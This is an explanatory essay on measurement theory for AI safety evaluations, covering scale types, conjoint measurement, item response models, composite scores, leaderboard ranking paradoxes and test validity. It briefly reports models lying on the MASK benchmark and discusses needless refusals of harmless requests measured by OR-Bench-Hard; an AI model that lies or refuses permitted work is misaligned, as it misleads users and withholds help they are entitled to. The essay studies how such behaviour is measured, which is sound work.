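Many safety scores are frequencies, which might seem to avoid the problem. If a system fails 10 runs in 100, its failure rate on those runs can only be 10%, so the rate is on an absolute scale. It is therefore meaningful to say that one system fails half as often as another.

A system that scores twice as well on a safety measure is not necessarily twice as safe. Suppose one developer cuts the success rate of an attack from 50% to 40% and another cuts it from 11% to 1%, so that both rates fall by ten percentage points. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt. That probability barely changes for the first developer, from 99.9% to 99.4%, but falls from 69% to 10% for the second.

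The single-attempt and ten-attempt failure rates rank any set of systems in the same order, because one is an increasing function of the other. But they give different gaps between systems, and the word "safe" is too vague to settle which gaps are right. The failure rate may therefore be only an ordinal measure of safety. Likewise, the 39-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the MASK leaderboard is an exact difference in how often the models lied, but not clearly a measure of how much they differ in honesty. A requirement can remove this doubt by naming the quantity to measure, such as the chance that an attacker succeeds within ten attempts.

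A failure rate may not even rank systems correctly by safety. A system that fails in 1% of runs by explaining how to culture a pathogen is not safer than one that fails in 5% of runs by telling a rude joke. The rate ranks systems by safety only if their failures are about equally serious and the testers ran the same attacks on each.

Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, describes an older version of this mistake. Psychologists routinely rescaled test scores by multiplying them and adding constants, which is permissible on an interval scale, and some textbooks concluded that the scores must be on an interval scale. Michell prefers the more coherent view that the structure of the property determines which changes are permissible, regardless of what people usually do with the numbers.

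### Properties that cannot be laid end to end

Equal steps in length have a physical basis because we can lay one-metre rods end to end. The physicist Norman Campbell argued in the early twentieth century that basic measurement always needs such an operation. On that view, basic measurement seems impossible for many properties. Minerals can be ordered by hardness, but nobody can combine the hardness of two minerals or the robustness of two models.

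In 1964 Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a property can have equal steps without any such operation. Their method, conjoint measurement, applies where two factors jointly affect a third property. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a gas, whose temperature and pressure together determine its volume. One can test whether temperature and pressure have additive scales, and construct those scales if they do, by knowing only the order of the volumes, without having measured them.

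The same test works for attack strength and task difficulty. The table below gives invented figures for the percentage of runs in which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) fails its task while under attack.

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak attack | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Medium attack | 10 | 25 | 60 |
| Strong attack | 20 | 50 | 80 |

If strength and difficulty add, we can assign a number *f* to each attack and a number *g* to each task so that the cells are in the same order as the sums *f* + *g*. This implies single cancellation, which means that an attack that causes more failures than another on one task must do so on every task. The table passes because its values increase down every column and to the right along every row.

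A stronger condition is double cancellation. For any attacks *a*, *b*, *c* and tasks *x*, *y*, *z*, with ≥ meaning "causes at least as many failures as":

if (*a*, *y*) ≥ (*b*, *x*) and (*b*, *z*) ≥ (*c*, *y*), then (*a*, *z*) ≥ (*c*, *x*)

The conclusion follows from adding the two inequalities. The first means *f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*), and the second means *f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*). Adding them and cancelling *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*) from both sides gives *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*) ≥ *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*).

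Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weak, medium and strong attacks, and *x*, *y* and *z* the easy, medium and hard tasks. The weak attack on the medium task causes more failures than the medium attack on the easy task (15 against 10). The medium attack on the hard task causes more failures than the strong attack on the medium task (60 against 50). So the weak attack on the hard task should cause at least as many as the strong attack on the easy task, and it does (40 against 20).

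If the strong attack on the easy task caused 45 failures instead of 20, rows and columns would still increase, so single cancellation would hold. Both premises of double cancellation would also still be true, but its conclusion would require 40 to be at least 45. No numbers for attack strength and task difficulty could then add up to reproduce the order in the table. Without such numbers, we could not use this table to define "twice the increase in attack strength". The strong attack might produce this pattern by bypassing the task altogether, so that an easy task offers little protection.

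Passing double cancellation is weaker evidence than failing it, because a three-by-three table whose rows and columns both increase will usually pass by chance: 36 of the 42 possible orderings of its cells satisfy the condition. Larger tables are less likely to pass by chance. Even then, Rizza explains, checking axioms one at a time on a finite set of data may not be enough, and the direct check is to solve the inequalities. For the first table, attack values of 0, 2 and 4 and task values of 0, 3 and 6 are a solution. But attack values of 0, 2 and 4.5 also work, so the table does not show whether the two steps in attack strength are equal. Luce and Tukey's theorem fixes the spacing, up to a choice of zero and unit, only if the levels are fine enough to match a step on one factor against a step on the other and no step is infinitely larger than another.

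Noise is a more practical difficulty. With 100 runs per cell, a gap between 40 and 45 could easily be chance, and testers would need nearly 800 runs per cell for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* quotes a more basic objection from an abstract, that nobody can determine magnitudes of this sort without other quantitative indicators, and that conjoint measurement is therefore practically useless. The example does rely on an indicator, the failure rate, but only to put nine cells in order, and any indicator that gave the same order would give the same verdict. The objection applies better to cases where people do not agree on the order.

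To build a scale of robustness, a regulator would put models in the rows of a table and attacks in the columns. Model A resists role-play better than model B, but B resists ciphers better, so the table fails single cancellation and the test ends.

### Do psychological tests measure quantities?

Psychologists have claimed to measure ability and personality for over a century, mostly without testing whether these attributes are quantitative, meaning that they have the additive structure of length and not merely an order. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, called this a pathology of science because researchers accept the hypothesis that the attributes are quantitative without seriously trying to test it, and then ignore the fact that nobody has tested it.

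Michell blames much of this neglect on Stevens's definition of measurement, which counts any assignment of numbers by a rule as measurement and so doesn't require anyone to ask whether the attribute is a quantity. Michell also thinks psychologists had reasons not to ask, because numbers made their subject look scientific and helped it win research grants. Those reasons may explain why the neglect lasted, but they have no bearing on whether intelligence is a quantity. Michell does not claim that it isn't. He says psychometricians would escape the charge if they admitted they were assuming that it is.

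Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede much of this for classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over endless imaginary repetitions of a test. That definition fits any test whatever, so no result could count against it. They deny that the charge applies to item response theory, a family of models that estimate a latent trait, an unobserved dimension along which people or systems differ. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability *p* of a correct answer satisfies

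log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

A person of ability 2 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 3. To apply the model to robustness, one would replace ability with a system's robustness, difficulty with the strength of an attack, and answering correctly with resisting the attack.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that ability and difficulty combine here without interacting, much as conjoint measurement requires, except that the model predicts probabilities and so allows for error. Researchers regularly test such models against data and reject those that fit badly. These tests jointly check the assumptions that the trait is quantitative, that only one trait is at work and that the curve has the right shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh do not consider this pathological, because scientists never test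 a hypothesis entirely on its own.

The reply is logically right, but Michell has a good objection based on how tests are made. Test designers usually start with a pool of items and discard those that fit badly. With enough effort, he says, one can find items to fit any model, so a good fit is weak evidence about the trait. When a model does fail, researchers tend to question its other assumptions rather than the assumption that the trait is quantitative. Discarding items carries an extra risk in a safety test, because the attack that doesn't fit the scale may be the unusual one to which an otherwise robust system is vulnerable. Removing it would improve the fit statistics and hide that vulnerability.

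Even a perfect fit does not settle whether the scale is an interval scale. If we write *A* for *e* raised to the power of ability and *D* for *e* raised to the power of difficulty, the Rasch model becomes *p* = *A*/(*A* + *D*). Equally spaced abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Both versions make exactly the same predictions, so we cannot use data to choose between them. A defender of interval scores can reply that length has the same freedom, since physicists could replace every length by its exponential and multiply where they now add. If we require a scale on which the factors add, we can choose only its zero and unit. This seems a fair defence, provided the people who use the scores know that "equal differences in robustness" means equal effects on the log odds of resisting an attack.

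Nonparametric item response models, which go back to work by Robert Mokken in 1971, assume less. They require only that the chance of success rises with the trait and that the curves showing this relationship for different items do not cross. They put people and items in order but do not measure the distances between them. Michell cites two specialists, Sijtsma and Molenaar, who observe that order is enough for many applications of tests. Order is also enough for a rule that a system must be at least as robust as some reference system.

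### From readings to results

Testers see transcripts and a judge's verdicts. From these they have to infer the relation "at least as robust as", which the discussion so far has treated as observable. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) describes a newer, model-based account of measurement that starts by distinguishing an instrument's indications from measurement outcomes. Indications are readings such as the digits on a display, while outcomes are claims about the object with some uncertainty attached. Inferring an outcome from indications requires a model of the instrument, the object and their surroundings.

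Suppose an automated judge flags 12% of the responses of each of two systems as harmful. People check a sample and find that the judge catches 90% of harmful responses from both systems. It also wrongly flags 3% of the first system's harmless responses and 8% of the second's, because the second system quotes the dangerous request when it refuses. Correcting for these errors gives a true rate of (12 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 10%, for the first system and (12 − 8)/(90 − 8), or about 5%, for the second. The first system's rate is about twice the second's even though the judge flagged both equally often, so testers could not rank the systems without a model of the judge's errors.

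This is awkward for a theory that begins with observed relations. *Two Myths of Representational Measurement* (Tal, 2021) makes this objection. It denies that researchers can infer the qualitative structure of objects from data before assuming anything about quantities, and that only a mapping from such a structure can justify the numbers. On the model-based account, the numbers are justified by coherence, which means they should fit background theory and agree across different instruments, environments and models.

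Rizza accepts most of this as a description of physics but thinks it misses the purpose of measurement theory. For Rizza, the theory is meant to explain what information a set of numbers encodes, so that a reader knows how to interpret them, rather than to tell experimenters how to measure. Researchers can start with numerical data and look for the structure afterwards. Rizza's best example comes from the study of hearing. Experimenters play two tones and ask the listener to produce one midway between them in loudness. Listeners consistently produce a louder tone when the two are played in one order than in the other, so a theorist who wants a scale for this task can't assume that order is irrelevant, as it is for an ordinary average.

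The two positions seem compatible. A tester needs a model of the judge to estimate failure rates from the judge's flags, and needs the axioms to know whether "twice as robust" means anything even if those rates are correct. Vessonen's *Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* similarly argues that each of the two traditions in its title covers only part of measurement.

Tal's account also suggests how a crude order can become a proper scale. People could rank things from hot to cold long before anyone had a thermometer. In the nineteenth century Ernst Mach observed that different fluids expand at different rates, and argued that no fact settles which of them expands evenly until someone chooses a standard. Experiments could still guide that choice, because they had shown that thermometers filled with some fluids gave more reproducible results than others. The concept of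 temperature and the instruments for measuring it then improved together, each helping to refine the other. Robustness might develop in the same way. Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires will, because what they should measure depends on ethical considerations as much as on stability. Honesty and fairness seem closer to well-being than to temperature in this respect.

### Two proposals for AI

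Perrier would require every measurement of an AI system to come with a declaration of the objects and relations under study, the numbers that represent them, the mapping from the objects and relations to the numbers, and the changes of scale that preserve the information. For a robustness test, the declaration might read as follows.

- Objects: five named models, in fixed versions, with the relation "at least as robust as" against a published set of 500 attacks.
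- Numbers: 0 to 1, ordered by ≥.
- Mapping: the share of attacks that each model resists.
- Permissible changes: none if the claim is about that share, and any increasing function if the claim is about robustness.

The last line is the useful one, because the developer has to decide whether to claim a frequency or an amount of robustness. Perrier offers an outline but does not test the axioms for any particular property. A developer could also write "ratio scale" in the fourth part without evidence, but an auditor would then have a definite claim to challenge.

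*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents scales for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each scale has a rubric with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on one kind of demand is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

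The method fixes a weakness of ordinary averages, which depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly. If the test had contained many more copies of the hardest ones, Llama's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its estimated ability would have stayed at 4.3. Adding another model to the comparison also doesn't change the estimate, whereas it can change estimates from item response models.

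Zhou and colleagues also claim that these are ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They base the levels on rarity. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer a question at each level as at the level below. Carefully calibrated levels would form a ratio scale for the logarithm of rarity, with zero for questions that demand nothing. But one could equally measure demand by rarity itself, and a level 6 question would then be a thousand times as demanding as a level 3 question. As with failure rates, the scale type is clear for one quantity but unclear for the property people care about.

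Their other arguments are weaker. They suggest that doubling the demand halves the log odds of a correct answer. But on a logistic curve that crosses 50% at 4.3, the log odds are proportional to 4.3 minus the level, so doubling the level from 2 to 4 reduces them from 2.3 units to 0.3. They admit that the rubrics only describe ordered categories, but reply that researchers usually treat ratings with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales, which is the custom Michell objects to. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a consensus of human raters (0.86 on average, where 0.7 is the usual threshold), but raters can agree on a question's category even if the categories aren't evenly spaced.

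Many uses of the scales don't depend on the ratio claim. Zhou and colleagues describe a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four dimensions, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that it will fail because its second ability is lower than the second demand. This prediction only compares each ability with the demand on the same dimension, so relabelling the levels wouldn't change it, as long as the new labels kept the same order and applied to both abilities and demands. It also doesn't require ranking whole systems, so it works even for models that, like A and B, are each better than the other at something.

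## Combining several measurements into one score

A regulator who asks whether a system is safe usually wants one answer, so most published safety scores are composites, which combine several measurements into one score. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages scores on five datasets. Whether such an average is meaningful depends on how its parts relate to the property being measured.

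### Reflective and formative composites

Ten thermometers in a room all rise when the room gets warmer, because the temperature causes the readings. It makes sense to average them, since each has its own small error and the errors tend to cancel. Psychologists treat many questionnaires the same way. They assume that melancholia causes low mood, tiredness and poor sleep, so the answers to questions about all three reflect it. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, write this reflective model as

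*y*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*η* + *ε*ᵢ

where *η* is the trait, *y*ᵢ is the response to item *i*, *λ*ᵢ is the strength of the trait's effect on that item, and *ε*ᵢ is error.

In a formative composite, the indicators make up the property. Hospital staff check a newborn baby's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. They give each sign 0, 1 or 2 points, as the medical news site Healio (2015) describes, and the total is the baby's Apgar score. Virginia Apgar, who introduced the score in 1952, decided which signs to count and gave them equal weight. The general form is

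*η* = *γ*₁*x*₁ + *γ*₂*x*₂ + … + *ζ*

where each *x* is an indicator, each *γ* is its weight, and *ζ* stands for whatever the indicators leave out. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, point out that people use "formative" for two different things. Divorce and job loss really do cause stress, so there is a fact about how much each contributes, and *ζ* covers the other causes. If someone simply defines a score as a weighted sum, *ζ* is zero and the weights are a choice. The Apgar score is a sum of this sort, and so is any safety score whose makers decided what to include.

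The two models differ in what should happen when someone changes a single indicator directly. *Formative and Reflective Models*, a note on rasch.org, explains that in a reflective model the change should not affect the trait. For example, holding a match under one thermometer raises its reading without warming the room. The Apgar score follows a formative model, so it should rise if a baby's breathing improves and nothing else changes, because breathing is one of its components.

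Correlation among the indicators is evidence for a reflective model. If the trait and two items all have a variance of 1 and the errors are independent, the correlation between the items is *λ*₁*λ*₂, so two items that each reflect the trait with a strength of 0.8 should correlate at 0.64. If they hardly correlate, at least one of them hardly reflects the trait. A strong correlation is less conclusive, because items can correlate for other reasons. For example, children's height and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age, not because they reflect a single trait.

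A formative composite doesn't need correlated indicators, and dropping those that don't correlate can ruin it. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar (2017), in *Judging the Neonatal Abstinence Syndrome Assessment Tools to Guide Future Tool Development*, discuss a score for babies withdrawing from opioids that adds up points for crying, convulsions, mottled skin and other signs. The score looks reflective because withdrawal causes all of these signs, but they vary a lot between babies and some correlate poorly. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar conclude that the signs together make up the *severity* of withdrawal and that each should be weighted by how serious it is. Keeping only the items that correlate well might remove a sign as serious as convulsions.

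A formative composite needs a defence of its weights. Avila and colleagues describe several ways to choose them. Researchers can ask people to choose between outcomes, such as cancer treatments that differ in years of survival and in damage to bladder function. They can also have experts agree on the weights, or fit weights that predict some outcome. If they fit the weights, the meaning of the score depends on which outcome they picked. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, call this interpretational confounding and conclude that formative measurement is not an equally attractive alternative to reflective measurement. That seems right where a single trait exists, but it is little help where the property is a mixture. Fitting may also be impossible. Westgate and Gomez-Pomar note that nobody can observe a baby's true need for treatment, so doctors have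 to judge the weights by experience. AI developers have a similar problem because they have no record of the total harm each model has done.

Weights that work well for one purpose may not suit another. A joint statement by American paediatricians and obstetricians, *The Apgar Score* (2015), endorses the score for reporting a baby's condition just after birth but warns against using it to predict whether an individual baby will die or have neurological problems.

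### How a test of dimensionality works

Suppose a developer says that a high score on a refusal test shows a strong tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is a reflective claim, because it says that one tendency causes the responses, and researchers can test it with an item response model. The Rasch model uses only ability and difficulty. The two-parameter model adds discrimination:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

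Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates models above its difficulty from models below it. When *a* = 1, this is the Rasch model. When *a* = 3, the chance of passing rises more steeply, from about 5% one unit below the difficulty to about 95% one unit above it.

When one model does better than another on some items but worse on others, the items measure more than one ability. In the earlier example, model A resisted role-play better than model B but resisted ciphers worse. A single ability can't explain this, because the model with more of it should do better on both. We can account for two abilities by replacing *a*(*θ* − *b*) with the sum *a*₁(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) + *a*₂(*θ*₂ − *b*₂). Different pass rates on different items aren't enough to show that a second ability is involved, since some items may just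 be harder.

Adding dimensions to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data used to build it, even if they only capture noise. Researchers therefore hide some of the responses, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. They often score the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.693.

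### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

Stewart, Botter and colleagues applied this method to HELM Safety in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026). Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models in the study had average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. These datasets are saturated, meaning almost every model passes almost every item, so they do little to distinguish the models. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, left enough variation to study.

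Stewart and colleagues used 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI judges had scored each response, which passed only if both gave it top marks. The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, predicted them with each of the models below, and repeated this with five different splits of the data.

| Item response model | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden responses |
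|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 |
| Two-parameter with a minimum pass rate for each item | 1 | 0.322 |
| Two-parameter, dimensions found from the data | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per subject area | 7 | 0.255 |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single dimension. The two-parameter model includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well. It fitted them much worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed. The fair comparison, which Stewart and colleagues also make, is with the Rasch model's 0.322. The three-dimensional model raises the geometric mean probability given to the actual outcomes from 72% to 77%. It did better in all five splits, so the gain is probably not luck. The data don't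 show whether there are three dimensions or seven.

The copyright items account for much of the difference. Ability on the direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on the contextual ones, but at only 0.451 with ability on the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorized the text, which has little to do with judging whether a request is harmful. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still beat one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which they say doesn't establish two distinct properties. For someone who cares only about dangerous requests, a single score without the copyright items may be good enough.

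Stewart and colleagues also tested whether results depend on who developed the model. If one tendency drives all the responses, models with equal ability should be equally likely to pass a given item, whoever built them. The researchers grouped 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by ability and compared pass rates within each band. They flagged an item only if the difference was larger than expected by chance, based on 5,000 simulated datasets with no developer effect. This method flagged 13 items, and a second method flagged 17. When they matched models separately on each of the three item types, the counts fell to 1 and 2.

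A single score can produce such flags by itself. Two models might have the same total because one is better at direct requests and the other at copyright, and then they will differ on individual items despite being "matched". But the drop in flags doesn't prove that this is why they appeared. The abilities used for matching are estimated from the same items being tested, so matching can hide a real difference between developers. The groups are also small, and models from one developer share training methods, so they aren't independent cases. The test doesn't measure which developer's models are safer on average. Closed models passed 78% of items and open models passed 51%, yet neither method flagged any item in that comparison.

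### One trait or several across benchmarks

The same question arises for whole collections of tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. Factor analysis finds a few underlying dimensions that approximately reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

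The researchers decided how many factors to keep by comparing each one with the factor of the same rank in random data. One version of this check supported three factors and another supported two, so they are confident only that there are at least two. They named the three factors "refusal strictness", "truthfulness" and "contextual harm". Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation of 0.01).

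OR-Bench-Hard gives models higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on it tended to do badly on HarmBench, so averaging the two scores cancels out much of the difference between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing harmless requests raised a model's score. A 25-item test then reproduced the ranking from HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and a similar refusal test more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.79 to 0.96.

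They call the unreversed average incoherent, which is true if it is meant to measure one trait. The reversed version does measure one trait, strictness, but it rewards a model for refusing to explain how to kill a computer process, which a safety score should not do. A buyer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones has two competing aims. The buyer can legitimately average the two measurements as a formative composite, provided the buyer can say how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise ask evaluators to justify the weights in any combined score. Weighting every test equally also needs justification, because a collection with five tests of refusal and one of truthfulness then gives refusal five times the weight of truthfulness.

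### Four ways to combine the parts

The table shows two invented systems and the percentage of test attempts on which each behaved well.

| System | Resists requests for help with weapons | Protects personal data | Avoids insulting social groups | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Q | 75 | 99 | 99 | 91 |

Q has the higher mean, although it helps with weapons in a quarter of attempts, compared with a tenth for P. Its high scores for politeness and protecting personal data offset these dangerous failures. A weighted mean always allows this, and the weights determine how much one score can offset another. With equal weights, a one-point gain in politeness makes up for a one-point loss in resistance to weapons requests. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, Q stays ahead until the weight on weapons exceeds 37.5%. At 40%, with 30% on each of the others,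 P leads by 90 to 89.4.

Taking the minimum rules out such trades. P then scores 90 and Q scores 75. But the minimum ignores every part except the worst, so P's score would not rise if it became perfectly polite. It also treats 90% on weapons as equal to 90% on politeness, even though ten failures in a hundred are much worse on weapons.

With separate thresholds, a regulator can be stricter where failure is more dangerous, for example by requiring 99% on weapons, 95% on personal data and 90% on insults. Both systems fail under these thresholds. Each threshold only requires that scores on that part can be ranked, so nobody has to decide how much politeness would make up for a weapons failure. However, missing a threshold narrowly counts the same as missing it badly, and the risk of failing by chance grows with the number of thresholds. If a system deserves to pass 20 thresholds but has an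 independent 5% chance of missing each through bad luck, it will miss at least one 64% of the time. More test items per part would reduce this risk.

A profile reports each part's score separately, which keeps information that a total loses. Three items scored from 1 to 5 have 125 possible profiles but only 13 possible totals. But readers then have to decide how much each part matters, and they may just average the numbers. A regulator can also set thresholds for the parts where failure is dangerous and use a weighted mean for the rest.

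### What Arrow's theorem means for leaderboards

Some leaderboards combine rankings instead of averaging scores. HELM, for example, has ranked models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins across all tasks. This avoids comparing points on one test with points on another. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats such a leaderboard as an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In one of the paper's examples, nine tasks rank three models as follows.

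| Number of tasks | Best to worst | Best to worst after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first X and Y tie with 10 wins each, and Z has 7. Adding W puts Y ahead of X, 19 wins to 16, even though the order of X and Y hasn't changed on any task and X still beats Y on six of the nine. Majority voting between pairs would avoid this problem, but here it produces a cycle, as it did for models D, E and F.

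The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no cleverer rule escapes all such problems. With at least three models and two tests, no way of combining rankings meets all five of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of rankings.
- Coherent ranking: the result ranks every pair of models and contains no circles.
- Pareto: if every test puts X above Y, so does the result.
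- Non-dictatorship: no single test always decides the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of X and Y depends only on how each test orders X and Y.

These problems are common in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, combined accuracy, speed and output length in HELM's results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In one subject, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 existing models, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 subjects. Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of models on eleven leaderboards and searched for weaker models that would most change their order if added. On more than half of the leaderboards, some model moved by at least half the length of the list. These are worst cases, but a developer choosing a weak model to enter could search for them too. The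 leaderboards whose tasks ranked models most differently tended to be the least stable.

The five conditions can't all hold, so every ranking method violates at least one. Win rates violate independence. Comparing every system with a fixed set of reference models reduces this problem, because new entrants then don't affect each other's scores.

Giving up universal domain means assuming that the metrics disagree only in certain ways. One such pattern is single-peakedness, which holds if the models can be ordered, perhaps by size, so that each metric has one best point and gets worse in both directions from there. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then produces a coherent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tried many sets of models and metrics, and counted how often the pattern held in all 57 subjects. It did for 99% of the sets that used only measures of accuracy, but for only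 33% of those that included speed or length. This approach therefore works best when the metrics already measure nearly the same thing, and it isn't reliable for a formative composite of refusal, privacy and truthfulness.

Evaluators who don't need a complete ranking can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Gordienko and colleagues tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine learning results. Majority voting gave a full ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

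Non-dictatorship can reasonably be given up when combining tests. A regulator could rank systems by resistance to weapons requests and use other tests only to break ties. Letting one voter decide an election this way would be unjust to the other voters, but that objection doesn't apply to tests. The only condition nobody has a reason to drop is the Pareto condition, which requires that a system that does better than another on every test also ranks above it overall.

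Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone. It doesn't apply to averaging the scores themselves, and adding a new system leaves the other systems' averages unchanged. But averaging assumes that a point is worth the same on every test. If systems range from 50 to 90 on one test and from 94 to 96 on another, differences in the average will mostly come from the first. Dividing each score by the spread of the tested systems' scores on that test corrects this, but adding a system can then change the spread and therefore the ranking.

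Checking a requirement often doesn't involve ranking systems. A regulator can decide whether one system passes by checking it against fixed thresholds, without knowing what other systems exist. But a buyer choosing among several systems that pass still needs a way to rank them.

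## Testing whether the score measures the property

A reliable score can still rank systems by the wrong property. To find out what a score measures, an evaluator has to compare it with something outside the test. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what to compare it with and what a good match would prove.

### Four accounts of validity

Some tests can be checked against a criterion, an outcome that everyone accepts as what matters. An employer who chooses machinists by a block puzzle can check whether high scorers become good machinists. Most personality traits have no such criterion, and neither does bias or honesty in an AI system. For these cases, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) proposes that the evaluator write down how the property being measured, or construct, should relate to other things, and then test those predictions. It calls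 this set of expected relations a nomological network.

In their example, a psychologist thinks that a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety. Students who score high on it sweat more after hearing that they failed an exam (a correlation of 0.50). The questionnaire could instead be measuring academic ambition. But fraternity brothers also rate the high scorers as tense (0.45), and the scores correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68). The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

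The developer of a bias test could make similar predictions. For example, training a model on stereotyped text should worsen its score, and teaching it to solve logic puzzles should not improve the score. If a prediction fails, the fault may be in the test, the theory behind the prediction, or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which.

Few constructs have a theory detailed enough for this. According to Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent*, Cronbach was complaining by 1980 that a typical validation report listed correlations without any argument to connect them. Two later psychologists tried to supply that argument.

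Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that all such evidence serves a single judgement, whether people are justified in interpreting and using a score in a particular way. A test can fall short because it leaves out part of the construct, or because its scores vary for reasons unrelated to it. Messick also wanted evaluators to examine the consequences of using a test. Suppose companies respond to a bias test by training their chatbots to avoid the subject of disability, and disabled users then get worse answers. An evaluator who follows Messick would ask whether this happened because the test left out part of fairness, such as answering everyone equally well. Critics object that a bad use does not make a measurement wrong, since a thermometer is just as accurate when someone uses it to turn patients away. This objection holds for thermometers but is less convincing for a word like "fair", because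 the harm may reveal a gap in the definition.

In Michael Kane's argument-based approach, the developer writes out every inference between a response and a decision, and the evaluator looks for the weakest. For a bias test, the developer might infer that the judge labelled the responses correctly, that the sample shows how the model usually answers such prompts, that the prompts resemble what users ask, and that the resulting rate is low enough for release. The evaluator can check the judge against human readers, the sample against repeated runs, and the prompts against records of real use. No measurement can show that a rate is low enough, so someone has to argue for that separately. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to AI and stresses that wider claims need stronger evidence. A system that solves International Math Olympiad problems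 can probably solve textbook linear algebra too, but the same result is much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. On this account, correlations are only clues to a cause, so the evaluator should try to explain how the property produces the responses. One way is to change the property deliberately and see whether the score changes too.

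In *Valid for What?*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) questions whether an instrument can be valid regardless of its use, as the causal account seems to imply. A person's weight causes the readings of the bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high, yet a doctor who needs the weight to calculate a dose should not use that scale. For a safety requirement, it seems best to combine the accounts. Borsboom and colleagues' condition must hold for a score to measure bias at all, and Kane's list covers the remaining steps to a decision. An evaluator still needs predictions like Cronbach and Meehl's, because nobody can observe this kind of cause directly.

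### Does the property have to exist?

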